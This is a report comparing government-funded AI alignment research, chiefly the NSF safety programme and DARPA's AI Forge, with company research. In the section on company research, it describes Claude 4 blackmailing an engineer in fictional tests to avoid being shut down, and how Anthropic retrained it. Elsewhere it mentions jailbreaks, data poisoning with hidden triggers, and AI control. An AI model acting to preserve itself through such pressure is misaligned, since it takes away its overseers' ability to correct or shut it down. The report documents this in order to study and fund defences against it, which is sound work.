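# What public science funders support in alignment research, and how it differs from the work of AI companies

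## How public grants and company research work

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Public funders, which are government bodies that pay outside researchers through grants or contracts, support it mostly at universities. Frontier companies, which train the most capable general AI models, employ their own researchers and study their own models. They include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Philanthropic foundations also pay for a good deal of the work, often in the same laboratories that governments fund.

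The field has five main overlapping branches. One is preference learning, which trains a system from judgements about which of two outputs is better. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) calls it a crucial part of getting language models to match human values. Companies use it in post-training, the stage that turns a model that only predicts text into an assistant or agent. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to get high scores from a second model, the reward model, that has learned to imitate the human judgements. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs of outputs.

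Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour, often from its internal workings, in the hope of catching faults that its inputs and outputs alone would not reveal. Robustness is a system's ability to keep working under unusual conditions or deliberate attack. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. Collin Burns of OpenAI said in a 2023 talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, that AI smarter than humans might arrive fairly soon and that "we currently do not know how to align these models." AI control keeps a system within set bounds even if its developers do not trust its aims, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model inspect what it does.

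### From a funding call to a student's paper

A grant begins with a funding call, a document in which the funder sets out what research it will pay for and on what terms. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) posted its call *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* on February 27, 2023, with a first deadline of May 26. Only US universities and non-profit research organisations could apply. They could ask for up to $800,000 for up to three years, or up to $1.5 million for up to four. Applicants had 15 pages to explain, in plain language, what safety would mean for the system in question and how they would test for it.

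An NSF programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator, reads the proposal and usually sends it to between three and ten outside experts. These reviewers judge whether the work would advance knowledge and benefit society, the criteria NSF applies to every proposal. In this programme, they also judged the safety plan. The programme officer weighs their advice and makes a recommendation to a division director. If the director agrees, a separate office checks the finances and issues the award as a single grant to the university. NSF's timeline allows 90 days for preparing a proposal, six months for review and 30 days for the paperwork, so funding arrives about ten months after the announcement. According to NSF, lead researchers submit 2.3 proposals on average for each award they win, and only 36% of those who won their first award in 2020 did so on their first attempt.

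NSF's first round of awards, worth $10.9 million, included a project by Sharon Li and Jerry Zhu, computer scientists at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The GRASP Lab, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania, also received a share, which it was publicising by December 2023. Li and Zhu's proposal concerned systems that encounter data unlike anything in their training. In a later talk at an NSF workshop, *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild*, Li and Zhu (2025) gave an example of the failure they had in mind, in which a driving system labels an unknown object a billboard with 95% confidence and judges it safe to keep driving.

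University grants mostly pay for people, many of them doctoral students. Shawn Im began a doctorate under Li in 2023. In March 2024 they posted a paper on preference learning, *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024), which ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted that May. They used DPO to train Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify), on statements that Anthropic had published. The statements were grouped by persona, such as an agreeable one, with 500 that fit the trait and 500 that did not. The model's task was to label each statement as one it would or would not make.

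The model learned some personas much faster than others, especially those for which its internal representations of fitting and unfitting statements were already far apart. Someone who trains a model on many values at once may therefore favour some of them unintentionally. Im and Li also reversed the labels to imitate a person trying to undo the training. A model that had been through preference training learned the reversed labels faster than one that had not. A second open-weight model, Mistral-7B, behaved similarly.

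The paper appeared thirteen months after the call, which is quick, but the link between grant and result is less direct than that timing suggests. Im and Li's acknowledgements thank the Air Force, the Navy, a philanthropic fund and NSF, the last under two award numbers. One of those numbers is probably the safety grant, since NSF numbers proposals by fiscal year and this one fits a 2023 submission, but it is impossible to tell which funding paid for which theorem. Their next paper took longer to appear. They posted it in August 2024, and Im lists it, under a new title, among the papers of a 2025 conference. Separately from these publications, the lead researcher must send NSF a report every year, then a final report and a public summary within 120 days of the grant's end.

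### From a fault in a model to a changed release

Company research can start from a product that misbehaves. In 2025, Anthropic ran an alignment assessment during training for the first time, on Claude 4, then its most capable family of models. One serious problem it found was that, in fictional test scenarios, the model sometimes took drastic action to protect itself or its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company looked for the cause and what it changed.

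They considered three explanations: the safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might not have covered some situations. They settled on the third. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chat, while the tests had the model use software tools on its own. In that unfamiliar setting, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned from the internet about how AIs behave in stories.

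Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in scenarios much like the test reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When Kutasov and colleagues produced new examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more such data to about 1%. They also tried training on conversations in which a human user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. This reduced misbehaviour as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios did, with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better on a broader assessment of its conduct.

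Some of this work went into products quickly. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on the test-like scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues credit the wider set of methods, along with more routine improvements to data and rewards, for the better behaviour of Anthropic's models from Claude Opus 4.5 onward. Claude 4 came out in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 that November, so the fixes reached users in about six months. The public account came six months later, in May 2026.

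The company did this work without a funding call or an outside panel. The people who found the fault worked for the company that could fix it, and they could retrain the actual model, whereas Im and Li had to use a much smaller one that Meta gave away. But outsiders must take a good deal on trust. They cannot retrain Claude to check the percentages, and because the company made its routine improvements over the same period, they cannot tell how much of the gain in the released models came from the paper's methods.

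Some company projects do not begin with a product. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on systems that did not exist yet. Five months later, in less time than NSF allows for reviewing a proposal, Burns announced the team's first paper in the talk mentioned above.

### Three kinds of public funder, and the philanthropists

NSF is a basic science agency. Researchers propose their own ideas within the bounds of a call, and other researchers rank them. In its fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence and American Innovation*, NSF describes itself as the federal government's main funder of foundational AI research outside defence and says it provides roughly 25% of federal support for AI research at US colleges and universities.

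A defence research agency starts from a military need. The best known is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which hires programme managers for a few years at a time. Each manager picks a problem, chooses teams to work on it under contract, and can drop a team that misses its milestones. Some defence funding is less closely managed. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Office of Naval Research, which both supported Im and Li's paper, run grant programmes for university science that look much more like NSF's. The Air Force grant to Li, listed on her University of Wisconsin-Madison page, went to a project called "Human-Aligned Learning in the Open World", a title that doesn't suggest a military use.

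The UK's AI Security Institute is a newer sort of body, part of the government, whose staff test and study frontier models. It also makes grants to outsiders, for example through its Alignment Project. Those who choose the research are therefore close to people who handle the newest systems every week, which neither NSF's panels nor most university departments can offer.

The philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures helped fund the NSF safety programme. The call allowed them to observe the review process and read unattributed reviews, but NSF ran the process and made the decisions. Foundations also support laboratories alongside the government. A group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst thanks both NSF and Open Philanthropy in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), and Schmidt Sciences' page *Sharon Li* lists the Wisconsin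 researcher in the foundation's own AI safety programme. Michael Belinsky, who heads that programme, calls the science of AI safety "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government" in the Siebel School's *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*. He may well be right, but people who run grant programmes are likely to think their subject needs more money.

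### Why nobody agrees on the total

It is hard to say whether alignment research is underfunded without knowing how much money it gets, and there is no agreed figure. This is mainly because agencies seldom have a budget line called "alignment". In the fact sheet, NSF sorts its AI spending under headings such as algorithms, data, infrastructure and workforce. Anyone who wants a total has to go through individual awards and decide which ones count as alignment research.

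Robotics grants are the hardest to classify as alignment research or not. NSF's safety programme awarded $1,499,417 to the University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, a project on robots that help older people at home. Teaching a robot to act as its owner wishes is literally alignment, but it has little to do with language models that blackmail engineers. Searching award titles for "alignment" does not help much either. NSF's $500,000 award for *Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control* has the word in its title but deals with autonomous control systems in transport, healthcare and manufacturing. A $419,999 NSF award to Kaize Ding at Northwestern University is squarely about preference alignment, but a total based on the safety programme would miss it because NSF made the award outside that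 programme.

Fairness and security raise the same difficulty. NSF describes one project, at UCLA and the University of Illinois, as meant both to prevent bias and discrimination and to align AI systems with human values, so its funding can't be split between the two aims. The safety programme's call excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, but Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic list vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) among the alignment problems of Claude 4. A comparison that used each side's own labels would count this security work as alignment research for the company but not for the government.

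The first round of the NSF safety programme shows how much the choice matters. Going by NSF's short summaries, two of its eleven projects are plainly about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Most of the rest concern vehicles, robots, power grids and other autonomous systems. A strict count would include two projects and a generous one all eleven. The strict count is probably too low, because the Wisconsin grant probably helped to pay for Im and Li's paper, even though the project's summary mentions neither language models nor preferences. The $10.9 million also includes money from the programme's philanthropic partners.

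Academic researchers can receive both public and company money, so counting them is not a reliable way to measure public funding. Li lists awards from Google, Amazon, Meta and JP Morgan alongside those from NSF and the Air Force. Im holds an NSF fellowship and has interned at Apple. Companies also make grants. According to a note to Burns's talk, OpenAI moved more than $2 million it had meant to offer as prizes into Superalignment Fast Grants. To find out who funded a paper from a university, one has to read its acknowledgements, which rarely give amounts.

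Because there are no reliable accounts, a comparison of public funders and companies has to draw on several kinds of evidence. Funding calls show what an agency wanted, and award lists show what it funded, at least as applicants described the work beforehand. Acknowledgements connect papers to funders. Counts of published papers indicate each side's interests, but they miss research that companies don't publish. Computing prices and the terms of access to models show which experiments a university group could run. The technical reports that companies publish with their models are the best source on whether academic ideas end up in commercial systems, but they are also the least complete, because companies choose what to include.

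## What the National Science Foundation has asked for and paid for

In 2023 and 2024, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* was the nearest thing NSF had to an alignment programme, although its description of the research never uses the word "alignment". A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a self-driving car or software that helps doctors or courts make decisions. NSF also invited work on "foundational" systems that others might adapt for many purposes, which could describe large language models. It wanted researchers to prevent failures such as a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is a reasonable short definition of misalignment.

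NSF planned to spend $10 million in each of two fiscal years on about nine awards a year. It offered up to $800,000 for Foundation projects and up to $1.5 million for Synergy projects. Five Foundation and four Synergy projects at the maximum amount would use the full annual budget. Synergy teams had to promise experiments on a real learning-enabled system, or NSF would return their proposals without review.

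Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, presumably a quarter of the $20 million. It filed the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy employees could not appear on any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. However, NSF promised to share the researchers' annual and final reports with its philanthropic partners. The call had only two deadlines, the second in January 2024, and NSF has since archived it. A newer NSF programme, AI Forge, lets defence agencies and AI companies help choose university research.

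### What counted as safe

The safety claim in a proposal had to cover the whole system and be precise enough to test. Applicants could state it mathematically, with error bounds, or with an empirical measure. They also had to list the conditions under which the claim would hold and propose a technique for checking how far a given system met it. For a drone, the claim might be that it never hits the ceiling of a room, as long as its position sensor is accurate to within a few centimetres. The ceiling example comes from *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which records a meeting that Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, organised for the programme's researchers and others.

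Engineers think about bridges and aeroplanes this way, a comparison Federal News Network made when it covered the programme. Michael Littman, who headed one of the NSF divisions behind the call, was interested in software that stays safe as it keeps adapting to new data.

NSF allowed researchers to test a system against data from realistic but pessimistic conditions instead of requiring a proof that covered every possible input, which it thought might be impossible. In the call, NSF also suggested reverse-engineering a model's internal logic to find faults that ordinary testing would miss. In principle, a team that studied the internal workings of a chatbot could have applied.

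A safety claim is much harder to write down for a chatbot than for a drone. Nobody has a formula for a harmful answer, and the same answer about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger a teenager. The researchers at Alur's workshop concluded that safety matters no less in chatbots than in robots but is less well defined, and that strong mathematical bounds on the behaviour of language models are hard to get. Anthropic's work on blackmail would not have fitted the call well, because Kutasov and colleagues did not specify conditions under which a user could rely on the result.

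The call also ruled out projects that made a system safer only as a side effect of making it more accurate. Its exclusion of research on adversaries kept out most work on jailbreaks. NSF has long funded computer security through a separate programme, so it may have excluded this research to keep the two budgets apart. The exclusion is still odd for language models, since a chatbot that breaks its rules in response to a cleverly phrased request is not doing what its developers intended.

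The researchers themselves did not keep to this distinction for long. At the workshop in February 2025, one of the four discussion groups dealt entirely with attacks and defences. Its members wanted more research on data poisoning, especially in robots and in agents that use software tools. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that a later signal triggers bad behaviour.

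### Twenty projects, mostly about machines that move

The first round funded 11 projects with $10.9 million, slightly more projects and money than planned. The best guide to the second round is Alur's workshop, which was also the programme's meeting of grant holders. The agenda on the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* page lists 21 short talks by the programme's investigators. Twelve match first-round projects, which leaves nine, the number of awards NSF had planned for the year.

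Award records or researchers' own documents confirm that four of those nine are grants from the programme that began in 2024. The titles of talks suggest that the other five are too. The list could be missing a project, since Princeton's first-round team isn't on it. The round's total is also uncertain because award sizes vary widely. New Hampshire's award for a home-care robot is within $600 of the ceiling for a large project, while a Utah award of $439,425 is little more than half the ceiling for a small one.

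The table sorts all twenty projects by the system they study and their main method. First-round entries are based on NSF's short summaries, and a question mark means that a project's place in the second round is inferred. Several projects use more than one method, so some entries are judgement calls. "Testing" means a deliberate search for situations in which the system fails.

| Institution | Round | Subject | System | Main method |
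|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin-Madison | 1 | Detecting data unlike the training data | Classifier | Monitoring |
| Princeton | 1 | A supervisor that steps in when a robot is about to do something unsafe | Robot or controller | Monitoring |
| Virginia Tech, UC Berkeley | 1 | Power grids during rare events | Robot or controller | Testing |
| Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | 1 | Safety guarantees for systems that learn by trial and error | Robot or controller | Reinforcement learning |
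| Pennsylvania | 1 | Robots that learn from what they see | Robot or controller | Reinforcement learning |
| Harvard | 1 | Checks and fail-safes for generative AI | Language model | Proof |
| Illinois, South Carolina | 1 | Autonomous systems that adapt within guaranteed limits | Robot or controller | Proof |
| Pennsylvania, UC Berkeley | 1 | Linking a robot's design to its experience in use | Robot or controller | Monitoring |
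| Virginia | 1 | Rare scenarios that make self-driving cars fail | Robot or controller | Testing |
| Nebraska-Lincoln, Augusta | 1 | Verifying autonomous systems | Robot or controller | Proof |
| UCLA, Illinois | 1 | Safety constraints on AI that generates sequences, such as text | Language model | Proof |
| Georgia Tech, Cornell | 2 | Combining two styles of learning for control | Robot or controller | Proof |
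| Purdue | 2 | Finding and repairing faults in self-driving software | Robot or controller | Testing |
| Utah | 2 | Guarantees for goals learned under uncertainty | Robot or controller | Reinforcement learning |
| New Hampshire | 2 | A home-care robot taught by demonstration | Robot or controller | Imitation learning |
| Southern California | 2? | Safety in groups of interacting agents | Robot or controller | Proof |
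| Oregon State | 2? | Bringing an agent's norms into line with people's | Robot or controller (probably) | Revising the specification |
| Illinois | 2? | Locating and editing information inside a model | Language model (probably) | Interpretability |
| Illinois | 2? | Neural networks for data about networks | Classifier (probably) | Unclear |
| Ohio State | 2? | Long-term safety where people and AI interact | Unclear | Unclear |

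Fourteen of the twenty projects are about robots, vehicles or other controllers. Three are about language models or something close to them, and only one looks like interpretability research, even though the call invited it. A researcher at a frontier company would recognise perhaps five of these topics as alignment.

One explanation is the wording of the call. Asking for a precise safety claim and rigorous evidence favours people who already know how to supply both. Control theorists have spent decades defining sets of safe states and proving that a machine stays inside them. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, most of the programme's investigators come from control theory, formal methods (using mathematical logic to check that a system meets its specification) or the study of computer-controlled physical systems. The workshop's organisers therefore had to invite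 specialists in language and learning theory from outside the programme.

Another possibility is that few language-model researchers applied. In early 2023 they had plenty of other work, and some were leaving for companies. NSF keeps its reviews confidential and publishes information only about the projects it funds, so outsiders cannot tell whether reviewers rejected proposals about language models or received few.

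Open Philanthropy gave money because of potential risks from advanced AI, so from its point of view it is strange that much of the programme went to driving software, legged robots and electricity networks. One reasonable defence is that engineers increasingly use language models to control robots, and one of the workshop posters was about jailbreaking such machines. Methods for detecting when a system faces situations it can't handle reliably could be useful for physical systems and language models. But a good part of the portfolio is work on guarantees that depend on knowing which physical states to avoid, and these won't transfer easily to a system whose output is text.

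Alur's workshop also produced an argument for public funding, which is that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from, leaving the work to academics with government grants. The people making this argument hold such grants themselves, and it is too sweeping, since Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to stop Claude from blackmailing people. The argument works better for research that is years from any product, such as proofs about what a learning system can never do, and the programme mostly funded research of this kind.

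### Four of the projects up close

Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania started from the fact that designers can't foresee everything a robot will encounter. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Jillian Mallon, 2023) described their plan as a loop. They train a robot in many randomly varied environments and under the worst conditions they can think of before deploying it. Once in use, the robot should recognise when a situation is outside its training, then balance staying safe with learning about that situation. What it learns is used in the next round of design.

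Part of the project is to work out which data are most useful. A four-legged robot learns little about safety from walking across flat ground all day, but a lot from one slip on a patch of oil. Matni said that there was no quantitative theory of how much more useful one kind of data is than another, and that the team wanted to develop one. They planned to test their methods in a search-and-rescue exercise over rough terrain in unpredictable weather. "I'm okay with losing a few robots," Matni told Mallon, provided that the robot eventually succeeds. Later, at the workshop, Matni presented a result on the efficiency of training in randomly varied conditions, which belongs to the design half of the loop.

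In the New Hampshire project, Momotaz Begum and colleagues in gerontechnology and exercise science want a home robot to learn chores, such as clearing the breakfast table or turning off the stove, by watching caregivers do them. The robot has very little to learn from, because even a dozen demonstrations may be too many to ask for and there is no simulator of the person's kitchen to practise in. The robot may also copy caregivers' mistakes.

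According to Begum's workshop slides, six months into the award the team could identify bad stretches of a demonstration and discard them before training. They could also guarantee that the robot would reach the right place, by using the demonstrations to work out a region of states that the controller can keep it within. They could not yet guarantee that the robot's arm would do the job correctly once it got there. Nor did they know how to extract the safety rules that people follow without mentioning them, or what else would make a robot feel safe to an older person. The University of New Hampshire team still had more than three years of funding left, so these are open problems and not failures. They show how hard it is to provide an end-to-end guarantee, even for a robot in a kitchen.

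Harvard's project was one of the few about generative AI. According to NSF's summary, it would develop methods with "solid theoretical assurances" that systems like ChatGPT will not stray from their intended behaviour. At the workshop, Hanlin Zhang gave a talk for the project titled "The Impossibility of Strong Watermarking". A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text or images as the work of an AI, and a strong one would survive attempts to remove it. The project's theoretical results therefore included a proof that one proposed safeguard cannot work, which is useful to know before a government makes watermarks compulsory. Strictly speaking, this is research about adversaries, which the call had excluded.

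The Purdue project aims to find and repair faults in self-driving cars, which run several programs at once to perceive the road, predict what others will do, plan a route and control the wheels. Most existing tests check one vehicle in a simple scene. Tianyi Zhang, who leads the project, proposed to generate complicated traffic scenes automatically, search for those that end in a collision, trace each crash to the program responsible and repair that program. The abstract, CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*, includes plans for trials on physical vehicles and a promise to release the tools as open source. Anthropic's search for the cause of the blackmail was similar, except that nobody can isolate a separate planning module in a language model.

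### Awards outside the safety programme

Other NSF programmes have also paid for work that bears on alignment, sometimes more directly. One example is the award to Kaize Ding at Northwestern, mentioned earlier. The most relevant to interpretability is probably the National Deep Inference Fabric, for which NSF committed $9 million to Northeastern University and its partners in 2024. It runs large open-weight models on shared computers and lets researchers elsewhere inspect and alter the models' internal computations. This award alone is nearly as large as the whole first round of the safety programme, so the table above greatly understates NSF's interest in interpretability.

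The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), which NSF supports jointly with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes a broader view of what makes AI trustworthy. GW Trustworthy AI's *TRAILS Announces Second Round of Seed Funding* (2024) reported five new grants totaling $685,000. The subjects TRAILS lists include AI-generated health information, trust in autonomous vehicles, and gaps in education linked to race and location. Only the grant on frameworks for using language models in universities is mainly about such models, and it does not directly address whether a model pursues its developers' goals.

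Many of the individual awards concern robots that learn from people. Daniel Brown at Utah, who holds the $439,425 safety grant, also lists $305,523 from a collaborative NSF award called "Aligning Robot Representations with Humans". His safety grant funds work on guarantees about rewards, the scores that measure how well a learning system is doing. A robot that infers its reward from human behaviour may infer the wrong one and then pursue it very competently, and the reward models used in RLHF raise the same worry. Brown has given talks on RLHF and spoke at an OpenAI alignment workshop in February 2023, so his work is fairly closely connected to the companies' concerns even though it is labelled robotics.

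In another project, a person watches a system learn to drive or operate an exoskeleton, intervenes when it does something unsafe, and demonstrates the right action. The system learns from these interventions without any reward, so it has no score to exploit. CPS-VO's *Efficient Human-in-the-loop Learning for Human-centric Cyber-Physical Systems* lists AI alignment among the project's expected benefits.

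NSF has also paid for work on language models and attacks on them. An NSF abstract republished on the website Grant Engine describes a shared collection of data, models, attacks, defences and evaluation tools for language-model safety, and a public competition to test it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) came partly from laboratories at the University of Texas and the University of Massachusetts that several NSF awards help fund. NSF also gives some groups computing time through the National AI Research Resource, including the oversight project described in Drexel University's *Drexel Researchers Selected for Federal AI Research Pilot Program*.

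It is harder to find out which of these awards are still running. NSF cancelled well over a thousand grants in 2025, many because they aimed to broaden participation in science. The 2023 call had encouraged that aim, and several of the safety projects promised to pursue it. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, for example, gives priority in mentoring to students from underrepresented groups. That project seems to have survived. Grant Engine lists a closely matching abstract under a 2026 award number, with an end date of July 2027, and NSF often issues a new number when a researcher changes university. The public descriptions of the other safety projects mention no cancellations, but this is weak evidence that the projects are still running, because universities have little reason to correct old announcements.

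### A smaller request for AI

The safety programme was always a small part of NSF's AI spending. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request* puts the agency's planned AI funding for fiscal 2025 at $965.18 million. The programme's $10 million a year, some of which came from Open Philanthropy, would have been about 1% of that.

For fiscal 2027 the administration has asked for $655.23 million for AI, a 32% cut. It still treats AI as a priority, designating it a "Frontier Initiative" along with quantum information science. Funding for quantum information science would fall by 37%, and funding for advanced materials and manufacturing by 70%. The AI figure may overlap with other categories, so it is a rough measure of how much AI research NSF would support, and an even rougher one for safety research.

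The pages on AI list "interpretability, control and robustness of AI-based decision-making" and the interplay of AI and cybersecurity among the foundational subjects that NSF will support, but they do not name safety as a research topic. Much of the work in the table above could go ahead under those headings, and interpretability is now more prominent than it was in the 2023 awards. Researchers whose main subject is preference learning or scalable oversight would have to fit their work under "control" or "human-AI teaming". Academics are good at fitting their work to such headings, but the change makes it even harder to count alignment grants by keyword search.

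The cut also may not happen, because Congress sets NSF's budget and has been much more generous than the administration wanted. For fiscal 2026 the administration requested about $3.9 billion for the whole agency and Congress provided $8.75 billion. The budget document lists the AI figure for that year as "TBD". The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $18.9 billion for NSF in fiscal 2027, but an authorisation only permits Congress to appropriate money, and Congress has never come close to appropriating the full amounts in the act. The $655 million is therefore good evidence of the administration's priorities but not of what NSF will spend on AI.

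### How far to trust a grant record

A funding call is a reliable guide to what an agency wanted, because people inside the agency wrote it and applicants had to follow it. Abstracts are less reliable, because applicants wrote them while competing for money. For example, the Georgia Tech and Cornell project's abstract, in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats almost word for word a sentence from NSF's call about the weakness of systems "evaluated pointwise with respect to a fixed test set". The team may well believe it, but readers learn nothing from it about the team's plans beyond what the call already specified. A program that sorted awards by vocabulary would rate any applicant who copied NSF's stated aims as a close match to them.

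The funding figures are more reliable, but some are easy to misread. NSF gives each university in a collaborative project its own award number, so counting award numbers overstates the number of projects. A grant that moves with its researcher can appear twice. Brown's list of grants sometimes gives both a project's total and his own share, which was $765,762 for one $11.9 million surgical-robot project.

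The summaries mostly leave out what the researchers did later. Neither Harvard's hints at a proof about watermarks, nor Wisconsin's at Im and Li's paper. Such omissions make a count of alignment research too low, but the count could also be too high, since researchers may promise to align AI with human values and then spend three years on something narrower.

Grant records are least informative about whether anyone used the results. NSF asked for principles that practitioners could apply, but it did not require a partner who intended to apply them. It posts researchers' closing summaries unedited, but most summaries for the three-year grants from 2023 do not exist yet because those grants are only now ending. Researchers can report only the uses they know about, and a company that used a method for its own models would not have to tell anyone.

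## AI Forge: university research chosen with defence agencies and AI companies

AI Forge is a US programme that pays universities for short projects on interpretability, AI control and robustness. DARPA leads it and NSF co-leads, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They announced it in June 2026. Its subjects are closer to what frontier companies study than those of most earlier NSF safety awards. The companies helped choose these subjects, along with defence and intelligence agencies, which is unusual for publicly funded research.

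### From one line in a plan to fifteen challenges

The programme comes from a recommendation in America's AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. The plan called for DARPA to launch a technology programme with CAISI and NSF on these three subjects. In January 2026 the agencies held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence bodies, and other officials. The workshop led to a 16-page DARPA report, *AI Forge*, which also draws on conversations with the people who wrote the plan. The report does not name the eight companies.

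The report sets out 15 challenges, five in each of three research areas, which DARPA calls thrusts. Each challenge has a question and about a paragraph of background. The report gives no budgets and does not indicate which challenges matter most.

The interpretability thrust begins with the difference between correlation and cause. Suppose a model that reads satellite images keeps mistaking lorries for missile launchers. Many current methods could show that each time, a part of the model that responds to long shadows was active. That doesn't prove the shadows caused the mistakes, because the same part might also be active when the model gets the answer right. To test for cause, researchers would suppress that part and check whether the mistakes stop. Academics have done such experiments as proofs of concept. DARPA wants methods that work in real operations, so that an operator can predict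 how a model will behave under stress and audit what it did. It also hopes the same tools could extract new scientific ideas from models trained on scientific data.

Another interpretability challenge is to explain failures that appear only after a long series of steps, in systems whose internals the investigator cannot see. An agent that manages spare parts might misread a message on Monday and order the wrong engines on Friday. The cause could be that message, some other outside input or a gradual drift in the agent's behaviour. Existing tests mostly change one input and compare the outputs, which works for short exchanges. Over a week of work, a change on Monday alters everything that follows, so it is much harder to tell which difference mattered. DARPA wants tools that monitor the system continuously, keep records that investigators can verify, and use those records to find the cause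 and determine who is accountable. University teams could do much of this work without special access to a company's model.

One robustness challenge is about data poisoning, which researchers at NSF's 2025 workshop also wanted to study further. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to guarantee that a dataset drawn from the whole internet is clean, and warns that a small, fixed number of manipulated files can be enough to plant a hidden trigger. Researchers should therefore assume that some bad data will get through and look for ways to limit the damage. They might prove a limit on how much any small part of the data can influence the model, find training methods that are harder to poison, or design tests that reveal a trigger's effects even if nobody finds the files that caused it. They have to specify what kind of attacker they assume and at which stage of training the attack happens.

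A proven limit would be the most valuable of these results and is probably the hardest to get. Models learn many useful facts from a handful of documents, so a training method that ignored small groups of documents would make models safer but also keep them from learning such facts.

In the control thrust, DARPA uses "control" broadly, to include getting AI systems to do what their operators intend. It wants verifiable evidence that today's systems do this, and groundwork for keeping people in charge of more capable ones.

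### A year's money, with conditions

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities on June 1, described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. The budget cap for the first cycle was lower, at $1.5 million including overhead, according to the questions and answers in GovSignals' *About AI Forge* on the programme's website. The table compares the first cycle with a three-year Foundation grant from NSF's 2023 safety programme.

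| | AI Forge, first cycle | NSF safety grant |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum budget | $1.5 million, with cloud computing counted separately | $800,000 |
| Length | 12 months | Up to three years |
| Topic | One of 15 set challenges, revised every six months | The researchers' own idea, within the call |
| Application | Five-page abstract, then a pitch if invited | 15-page proposal |
| Who chooses | A governing council led by DARPA and NSF | NSF staff, advised by outside researchers |
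| Lead researcher | US citizen or permanent resident, giving at least 20% of their time | No general citizenship rule |
| Computing | Cloud computing and frontier models promised | Part of the budget, or a separate application |
| Results | Demonstration to the council; permissive open-source licence expected | Yearly reports, a final report and a public summary |

Comparing the maximum awards, AI Forge pays more than five times as much per year. But a doctorate takes much longer than 12 months, so a professor who takes on a student for an AI Forge project has to find the rest of the money elsewhere. The terms suit a laboratory with experienced staff and some early results better than they would have suited Shawn Im as a new doctoral student.

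The topics may also change before projects finish. By late November 2026 the agencies had replaced the original 15 challenges with nine, in four thrusts. The new thrust, AI assurance, covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change, and now includes the problem of checking scientific results that are beyond human expertise. Interpretability went from five challenges to two: predicting failures early and establishing their causes. Automated explanation no longer has its own challenge, as it did in the first cycle. A team halfway through a project on it could probably fit its next application under one of the new headings, but could not plan three years of work around the list. It is reasonable for the agencies to revise the list to keep up with a fast-moving field, but doing so puts slow research at a disadvantage.

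Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If it submits several, only the first that meets the rules is evaluated. A university whose researchers have several good ideas must therefore choose one before any outside expert sees them. The submission must include a letter of endorsement from the university's administration, which gives administrators considerable say over the choice.

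The citizenship rule prevents some researchers from leading projects. A scientist on an H-1B work visa can serve as a technical lead but not as a principal investigator or co-investigator. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must complete extra forms and get approval before the pitch stage. The restriction matters because AI departments recruit heavily from abroad, but it is unsurprising in a programme that a defence agency leads.

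In return, universities should get resources they rarely have. NSF says the forum will combine academic talent with "frontier-scale compute, models and expertise". Applicants in the first cycle had to estimate how much computing or how many model credits they needed, with no fixed ceiling. Model credits normally let researchers send requests to a company's model and read its replies, but they do not usually give access to the model's internal workings, which are the subject of the causal interpretability challenge. The published terms include no commitment to provide that access. Without it, teams working on the challenge would have to use open-weight models, which are already available to them.

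### Who runs it, and what it has funded

Nearly 130 universities and military academies responded to DARPA's request for information in three weeks, with one response allowed per institution. DARPA takes this as proof of urgent national demand for such a programme. It is at least as good evidence that universities want to be eligible for new money, since responding took no more than eight pages and put them on a list of potential partners. They also had to accept that company representatives who later joined the forum might read their responses.

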